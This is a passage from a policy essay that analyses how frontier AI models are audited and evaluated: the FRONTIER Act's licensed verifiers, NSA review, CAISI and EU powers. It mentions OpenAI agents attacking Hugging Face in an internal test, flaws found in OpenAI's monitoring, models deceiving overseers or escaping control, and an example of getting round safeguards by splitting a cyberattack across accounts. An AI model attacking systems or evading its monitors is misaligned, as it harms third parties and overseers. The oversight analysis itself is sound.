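After the dismissals, Balesni feared that OpenAI would use them as an excuse to cut METR off. It didn't, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. That counts in OpenAI's favor, especially as METR had just published embarrassing findings. But a company can express displeasure by agreeing to a smaller project than the evaluator wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed METR's proposal out of displeasure, for security reasons, or because it was a first attempt. A legal right of access would remove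 this doubt and most of the evaluator's reason to be tactful.

Evaluators can also depend on companies for free computing. Testing a frontier model thoroughly requires running it many times, and the company can waive the charge. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside testers included funding or subsidized computing, along with company review of drafts. Waiving a $500,000 charge for a study would be worth as much to the evaluator as a $500,000 grant. Letting evaluators accept free computing may be more sensible than making them spend scarce donations on the models they are testing, but they should disclose its value, and the company shouldn't be able to withdraw it during an audit.

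Some evaluators also sell products. Goodfire will use its own software platform at OpenAI, and a satisfied OpenAI could become a large customer for it. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi. Turning down that much money is fairly strong evidence of independence, but most firms would struggle to write a scathing report about a company that might make such an offer next year. Congress addressed a milder version of this conflict in accounting by barring auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI could let Goodfire either supply a company or audit it, but not both.

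Staff ties are harder to regulate. Evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of specialists, so an assessor may be examining a former colleague's work or hoping for a job at the company. Staff ties can also bias an evaluator against a company. An evaluator might hire someone the company fired, who may know exactly where to look for problems but also have an understandable grudge. A waiting period before anyone audits a former employer would help with both kinds of bias.

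A nonprofit that accepts no fees has to get its money from donors. It may hesitate to hurt an AI company's value if a major donor owns shares in the company, or to publish a reassuring report if the donor is convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe. A public fund financed by a levy on AI companies would weaken both influences, as long as the companies had no say in which evaluators received the money.

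## The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organizations

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give outside evaluators a legal right to much of the access they now have to negotiate for. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

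The bill would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments, and the company would choose the auditor for each.

### Which companies need which audit

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company's other duties under the bill depend on its size over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies.

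| | Revenue | AI development spending | Required audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

A company has to meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. One that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would need neither audit, however dangerous its models were. The revenue test is strange, because a laboratory with rich backers and no customers could still build a dangerous model.

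A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model with slightly fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, only Congress could extend the law to that model.

### The yearly compliance audit

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how weak a company's commitments could be.

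Each year the company would hire a third-party auditor to check its compliance. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would be entitled to access the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, although the company could make it work on site and restrict its note-taking. OpenAI's current assessors have no comparable right of access.

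A company that broke its framework would also be breaking the law. If it promised to test a model's hacking ability before release but ran the test two days late, it might owe up to $1 million for each day. Such penalties would give companies a much stronger reason than they have now to want a lenient auditor.

But the compliance auditor wouldn't need a license. No agency would inspect its work, and the bill contains no penalty for doing it badly. The auditor would give its report to the company, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the company learned in the tenth month that the report would be unfavorable, it could dismiss the auditor and hire another before the yearly deadline, and the bill wouldn't require it to disclose the switch.

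### Licensed assessors and the standard they apply

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. IVOs resemble the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

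The IVO would assess the company's framework, management, monitoring and response to the risks it detects. Its work would cover models that only the company's staff use, as well as those the public can use.

The bill addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

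That standard leaves much to the assessor's judgment. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, while a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected loss of $50 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 5% calculates a loss of $250 billion and fails it. Both may be honest, because nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, but the company can choose the assessor who would pass its model.

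The standard also allows a more useful model to pose more risk. The company will usually supply the evidence that its model is useful, and many of the people at risk may never use it.

### One adverse finding, day by day

Suppose an IVO discovers that an attacker can get around a company's safeguards by splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests and spreading them across several accounts. The IVO finishes its report on March 1.

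1. On March 1 the IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The report describes the weakness, recommends a fix and lists any limits on what the IVO could examine. The lead assessor certifies that it omits nothing important.
2. By March 15 the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within seven days of receiving that answer, so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
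4. By March 31 the company files its own report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion. By the same day, it must publish a summary of the original findings and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

The IVO would decide how often to report, but it would have to do so at least every six months. If it learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. The company would then have 21 days to complete a similar exchange.

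The agency would learn of a problem much sooner than under section 10A, which gives a company's managers and directors a chance to deal with an illegal act before the SEC is told. The company also couldn't suppress the report by refusing to pay for it. But the bill doesn't prohibit an IVO from showing the company a draft, so the two could still negotiate over the findings before March 1.

The bigger weakness is that after March 22, section 5 doesn't require the company to do any more, even if the IVO says the company's response is inadequate. The section's civil penalties cover a company that fails to hire an IVO, give it access, answer its report or publish the findings, but not one that does all of those things and leaves the safeguard broken.

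The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," but that phrase is in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to developers. Without such a regulation, mostly publicity and the fear of lawsuits would push a developer to fix the safeguard. The bill doesn't protect developers from lawsuits, and a company that had ignored a written warning would look bad in court after an accident.

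The company has to publish the March 1 report but not the IVO's later opinion on the company's response, so the public might not see that opinion. The bill also exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so a journalist probably couldn't get the opinion from the agency either.

The Act has a better safeguard against excessive redaction. A company could remove information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and similar interests, and it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the system, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Outside researchers and the IVO itself would have no right to request a review. Still, having an official who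 can read the full report review redactions would improve on OpenAI's summer review, in which the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

### When the danger is imminent

If an IVO determines that inadequate precautions create an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Under Secretary, within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the company to suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use by the company's own staff. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide, and the Secretary can also act without a referral.

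A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there isn't time. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic complained in June that it had seen almost none of the evidence behind the government's action against Fable 5. Under this bill, a company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The company couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the order became final, except by arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

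The bill would also stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, might avoid these limits.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, any such chance that exists today is "present," even if the disaster is years away. A cautious IVO might then refer nearly every serious weakness to the Secretary, while another might wait until an attack was under way. The Under Secretary could reduce the confusion by publishing examples.

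### How the bill changes an IVO's incentives

The FRONTIER Act barely reduces what an IVO stands to lose by reporting honestly. The company chooses the IVO and presumably pays it, and the bill doesn't prevent the company from replacing the IVO after a harsh report.

Section 5 also has no rule on fees. Section 4 bans payment that depends on the result, but only for compliance audits, so the ban doesn't apply to the IVO. The ban matters more for the IVO, because its adequacy assessments depend more on judgment than compliance audits do and are harder to check afterward. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could include the ban in them, but the bill doesn't require this, and a later Under Secretary could remove the ban.

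The licensing rules don't specify how an IVO can be independent of the AI industry if all its income comes from AI companies. IVOs would have to disclose their sources of funding, but this wouldn't make them less financially dependent on those companies.

#### The threat to the license

An IVO's strongest incentive for honesty is the risk of losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate precautions. The IVO can avoid this only by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the company didn't carry out the fix.

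This exception rewards an IVO for reporting problems in writing. It could also encourage an IVO to protect itself by listing many possible weaknesses in every report, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The wording limits this tactic because the exception applies only if the IVO recommended a fix that would have worked and the failure wasn't due to any deficiency in its assessment.

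The "must revoke" requirement is weaker than it sounds because it applies only once the Under Secretary finds that the precautions were inadequate. An official who wanted to avoid a crisis could choose not to investigate, especially if there were few other IVOs to take over the work. The bill doesn't expressly provide for a milder penalty, such as a suspension or a fine, though the regulations might.

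#### Immunity and penalties

IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless an IVO's willful misconduct resulted in death or serious physical injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO deliberately ignored a weakness and the resulting cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, nobody could sue the IVO for the damage.

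There is a reasonable case for some immunity. An evaluator with a $20 million budget can't pay a $5 billion judgment, so liability beyond $20 million would hardly make it more careful, and might well make it refuse the work in a field that already has too few qualified people. But the bill grants more immunity than this argument justifies. Congress could keep some penalty for carelessness by limiting damages to a multiple of the IVO's fee or requiring IVOs to carry insurance. The compliance auditor, who doesn't need a license, gets no immunity.

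Section 5's civil penalties also apply only to developers. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a misrepresentation, but the sanction it provides is loss of the license. Other federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency, and this would probably apply. California's SB 1047 would have allowed fines for auditors but included no express power to bar them from future work.

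#### A possible back-check

The Act's best tool for exposing a false report is its clause on extra assessments. The Under Secretary may at any time require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report in order to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The clause isn't limited to the IVO that the company chose, so the Under Secretary could assign a second IVO to repeat the first one's tests, and the company would have to give it access.

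The Gujarat reform required back-checks, but the FRONTIER Act only allows them and leaves open who would pay the second IVO. If Congress made only one change to section 5, I would want it to require annual back-checks of a sample of findings at every very large developer, funded by an industry levy.

Either IVO would also need good records, and the bill's text supports Germer's complaint that it doesn't guarantee them. Companies and IVOs would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years, but no clause requires a company to log who approved a launch or which version of a model it tested. The Under Secretary could add a logging requirement to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

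### An office defined in one sentence

Almost everything in the bill depends on the Under Secretary, who would license IVOs, write the rules on conflicts of interest, read the reports and order the extra assessments. Yet the bill creates the position in a single sentence of its definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it. The bill doesn't require Senate confirmation, set a fixed term or protect the official from removal.

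The bill doesn't authorize any money for the office or give it special power to hire technical experts. It allows a fee on large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so critics have reason to worry that the office would struggle to judge an IVO's methods. The office would also have only 180 days to write rules on frameworks, on IVOs and on which changes to a model count as substantial, which is less time than the PCAOB had to get started.

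An earlier, more detailed version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), assigned licensing to CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | The new Under Secretary |
| Funding | $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus fees | None authorized; registration fees only |
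| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Very large frontier developers |
| What the IVO checks | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy |
| When companies need one | One year after the law passes | One year after the first license goes to an IVO with room for a client |
| Referral of imminent risks | To the Attorney General within seven days | To the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
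| License revocation if verified models prove inadequate | Required | Required, unless the IVO warned and the company failed to act |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| How long the audit rules last | Three years, unless Congress renews them | No end date |

The July bill improved on the earlier version by shortening the emergency deadline, protecting an IVO whose good advice a company ignored, and dropping a confidentiality clause. Companies might have used that clause to argue that the government couldn't regulate them based on information they had given CAISI.

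But it lost the funding and the hiring authority. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical staff up to roughly the vice president's salary, which is still far less than many frontier AI companies pay.

The missing whistleblower section matters more after OpenAI's October dismissals. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of AI law to the government, Congress or their own managers. That protection wouldn't clearly have covered an engineer who answered an IVO's questions, because an IVO is a private organization. The sponsors split much of the June draft among other bills, so Congress could restore the protection separately. It would fit better in the FRONTIER Act, with IVOs added to the list of those an employee can safely talk to.

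### Supporters and critics

The sponsors present the bill as a way to control severe risks without burdening small companies. Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. It likes that IVOs would compete to improve their methods, instead of Congress writing one test into law. But even Fathom, one of the bill's strongest supporters, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." The same gap appeared after March 22 in the example.

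OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including compulsory outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for such audits. OpenAI's support shows that a leading company thinks it could accept them, which may reassure people concerned about the cost but trouble those who think the audits are too weak.

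Anthropic has written its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, DC. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies better against a political decision, but it could be slower. The draft is based on an Anthropic framework that would cover companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include a rich laboratory with no customers, which the FRONTIER Act misses.

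Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote warns about regulatory capture and "regulatory moats," meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. It also points out that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same limit, since it wouldn't cover a hiring system that discriminated against a million applicants.

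#### Would the audits protect the biggest companies?

The worry about moats is stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. A start-up wouldn't need an audit until it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If a compliance audit cost $3 million a year, three years of audits would cost $9 million, or less than 1% of that spending. Only companies that had spent at least $10 billion in that time would need an IVO.

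IVOs also wouldn't have to approve a model before its release, so a queue wouldn't directly keep a competitor's product off the market, unlike in Europe, where the shortage of notified bodies can delay medical devices. But the public might use a dangerous model for months before an IVO reported on it.

A shortage of IVOs could still leave companies unable to comply. Existing companies have one year, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can accept a client. Suppose six companies qualify as very large and the first IVO has room for only one. If no other IVO is licensed during the year, the other five companies would be breaking the law and could each face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary would then be under great pressure to license weak applicants.

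The bill tries to prevent this. IVOs could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so a small group that knew only about biological weapons could contribute without its own license. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. A more direct solution would be to start the countdown only when there were enough IVOs for all the companies, as long as there was a fallback date.

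### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or openness about catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. The sponsors evidently intend the ban to cover existing laws, but the bill doesn't define "new," so a state might argue that a law already in force is exempt.

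States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive IVO reports and sue companies for the federal penalties, which would help if the federal government lost interest in enforcement.

The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws on AI development, but only for three years. The later bill would block a narrower range permanently.

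A single federal standard would save companies from paying for several overlapping audits and let the few qualified auditors spend more time on the models and less on the differences between state laws.

The main problem is timing. The limit on state laws has no delayed start, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the act became law. Compliance audits could begin a year later. If the Under Secretary took six months to write the licensing rules and another six to grant the first license, companies wouldn't need an IVO for about two years. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, companies would never need one. In either case, no state could require an equivalent audit in the meantime.

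This would repeat the mistake Congress made with the credit rating board in 2010, when it let an agency avoid a reform by doing nothing. The result could be worse here, because the states would also have lost their power to act. Congress could fix this by letting state audit laws stay in force until the federal audits began.

### The bill's progress

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and to its Science Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. That month, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House might vote on a larger AI package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill appears to have had no hearing, amendment or vote by early December.

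Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

The new majority wants to act on AI but hasn't settled how. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take away some of their authority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to push for a frontier AI safety law and sees bipartisan support, but considers the law's timing and scope uncertain while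 a Republican is president.

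## Proposals for government to evaluate models itself

The FRONTIER Act would have private assessors examine AI companies. Other proposals would have government staff test the models, so a company would have no auditor to choose, pay or dismiss.

Such tests are mostly evaluations rather than audits. A government tester could measure a model's hacking ability without learning whether the company had kept a promise to test the model before release.

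### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on November 10, 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write rules for "covered" models and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would review the models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

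1. On March 1 the company gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for deploying it.
2. The NSA has until March 31 to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
3. If it needs longer, the government can extend the review to April 30. The bill allows only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
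4. If the NSA recommends changes, the company generally has to make them before it releases the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the company can release the model anyway.

The company would have to go through this again before deploying a substantially modified version.

The last step protects companies from an agency that never finishes its review. But it also means an overworked NSA would let models through before it had finished reviewing them. If companies submitted 24 models a year and the NSA had the staff to review 12, half would reach the public this way. A broad definition of a "substantial" modification could easily double the number of submissions. Congress could at least require the NSA to announce each missed deadline, so customers would know the model's review was unfinished.

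A review before release would also come too late to address some of the risks that made the issue urgent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when the public had no access to them. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would at least cover models that only a company's staff use.

#### What the NSA knows

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearance argument is strong for weapons. A private tester can see that a model gives a detailed answer about a pathogen, but may not know whether the answer solves a problem that has held back weapons programs, because that history is secret. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that no private tester does.

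Clearances matter less for other questions, such as whether a model deceives its overseers or whether a company's monitoring works. METR and Redwood found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. They needed access to OpenAI's code to do this. Governments can also give private testers clearances, though that takes time.

The NSA would have a conflict of interest of its own, because the government wants to use these models. Three days after signing his June order on AI security, President Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA might be reluctant to delay a model that national security staff were waiting for, or might be harder on a company that refused to sell to the military. There is no evidence that either has happened, but Congress barred financial auditors from selling certain services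 to their clients because of a similar mix of roles.

### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

The government already reviews some models before release, but companies don't have to take part. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models."

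Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The public might get the model after the partners do. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, lists several ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could also create an attractive target for spies. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors would be targets too, but each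 would probably hold fewer companies' secrets.

#### Secret criteria

Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in August that the White House intended to keep the whole framework secret. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* points out that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so if the thresholds are classified, researchers won't know whether the order covers the model they are training. The same critic asks what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

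De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that some secrecy is necessary and that reviewing models before release is reasonable. She wants the government to publish the categories of dangerous AI capability but keep its tests secret, following the example of export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits, such as encryption strength, above which a product needs a license, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company can therefore work out its obligations without learning how the government would try to break its product.

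The government should not publish its tests, because a company could train its model to do well on them. But this doesn't justify hiding how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took or what it decided. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly statistics on all three. She would also give companies written reasons for decisions, let them appeal to another authority, and allow them to release a model if the deadline passes without a decision.

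The order may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. De Mooy says the process has depended on government pressure and on companies' judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In the summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. After seeing the shutdown, a company might well volunteer for a review. Without a legal basis for the pressure, though, the company can't easily challenge it, and the government can apply it to some companies and not others.

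Early access is another way to play favorites. De Mooy says about 100 organizations can use the reviewed models early, with no published criteria for joining them. A bank in that group can fix weaknesses in its software before criminals get the same tools, while a smaller competitor has to wait. The timing of reviews could also favor some AI companies. If one company's review took 10 days and its rival's took 60, the first would gain a valuable 50-day lead. Publishing deadlines and the reasons for decisions would make a pattern of favoritism easier to notice.

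### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed compulsory government testing a year before Gottheimer and Lawler did. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create a testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets.

Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over whatever it needed, including the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone who released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

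The table compares the bill with the other two reviews.

| | American AI Security Act | Executive Order 14409 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA | A group of agencies; the NSA decides which models are covered | Energy Department |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks | A wide range, including deception and loss of control |
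| Time limit | 30 days, plus one 30-day extension | Up to 30 days | None |
| After a bad result | The company generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations before release | No stated consequence | The company gets a report but can still release the model |

S. 2938 would forbid a company to release a model unless the company had taken part in the program and supplied the requested materials, but the results would not affect whether it could release the model. A company could learn that its model would help terrorists and still legally release it, unless another law prohibited the release.

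This makes more sense if the program's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight based on the test results. The program would also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing an AI that far exceeded human abilities. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

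There is a good case for learning from test results before setting a passing grade, since nobody yet agrees on what it should be. But testers are under less pressure to get results right when the results have no consequences, and Gujarat's regulator collected pollution audits for years and did little with them. A compromise would be to start with reports alone and add consequences on a date fixed in advance, so that they don't depend on a later decision by the agency.

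The bill also calls for independent third parties to conduct classified assessments, as far as feasible. These could check the government's own tests. None of the three reviews otherwise guarantees such a check. Government testers make mistakes, and a company that disagreed with a result would have more reason to trust a second team's measurement than another official's opinion.

### The Center that might do the testing

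The Commerce Department already has a specialist center for evaluating AI models. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the evaluation results.

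The Center has had unstable leadership and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that a White House office had recently asked the Center's staff to report to it informally.

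Critics worry that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more influence and money. Both could be right, since presidents tend to fund the agencies they care about and also to interfere with them. The loss of public reports is the more immediate problem, because nobody outside the government can tell whether an unpublished AI test was any good. When the government crash-tests cars, it publishes the results, so buyers can compare cars and outsiders can criticize the tests.

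#### Forty people and a few computers

The Center receives $10 million a year. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay and overheads, that covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues estimated that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees. At the same rate, 200 people would cost $50 million a year, a small fraction of what the companies they would test spend.

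Funding alone won't fix the shortage of experts. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up." The House's June draft would have let the Center pay more than the normal federal scale, and any serious plan for government testing needs similar authority.

Even a well-staffed agency would lack some of the tests it needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one proposed framework because there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even weapons and cyber capabilities. That framework would have the Center develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since the companies know their models best, but they shouldn't be able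 to veto the final test.

AI agents are especially hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the problem, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester has to examine every step the agent took to notice a serious mistake along the way. The American AI Security Act's 30 days may be enough to run a set of hacking tasks, but carefully reading thousands of long records of agents' steps could take much longer.

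#### Making the Center permanent

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would establish the Center by law. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has argued that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, according to another MeriTalk report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supports establishing the Center by law, but wants it to focus on standards.

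A standards body writes guidance that companies can follow, while an evaluator has to examine a particular company's model and sometimes deliver bad news. The House Science Committee's short official summary, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, describes identifying risks and improving coordination with industry, but mentions no power to demand a model. It lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, among the bill's endorsers. A permanent Center would be harder to abolish, but permanence alone wouldn't help it test a model whose developer refused access.

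Another bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Commerce Secretary establish an AI Risk Board in the same department within 90 days. It defines frontier models by what they can do, or could do after modification, in tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. That definition would cover a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would miss. But a developer may not know that its model is covered until someone tests it. De Mooy suggests using computing power to screen models and tests to judge their risk.

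### What Britain can test and Europe can demand

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a public evaluator can do useful technical work. In 2024 it and the American Center jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured the model's biological, cyber and programming abilities, got around its safeguards, and published their findings. The Associated Press puts the American Center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

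Governments can hire capable testers if they spend enough. But the British institute depends on companies' cooperation, because no law obliges a developer to submit a model, allow enough time for testing or fix what the testers find. Like METR, it might lose access to the next model if it complains about poor access to this one. Its public funding gives it less reason than a small nonprofit to worry about money, and it has staff who can see classified material.

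Unlike Britain, the European Union has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can do so when the information a company has supplied isn't enough to show whether it obeyed the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from an official panel of scientists.

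The Commission can demand access to a model through its ordinary software interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, provided they are independent of AI developers. These experts would be auditors assigned to the company, which would risk a fine if it refused them entry. The arrangement also eases the staffing problem, since the Commission can hire specialists for a few months instead of permanently.

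The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 yet, but this is only weak evidence that it is unwilling to, because its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Even so, Article 92 shows only that a legislature can write such a rule. Nobody knows how good the evaluations will be, or whether the Commission will use the power against a company backed by a friendly government.

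The power is also less useful if the Commission doesn't know when to use it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents companies must report.

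### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

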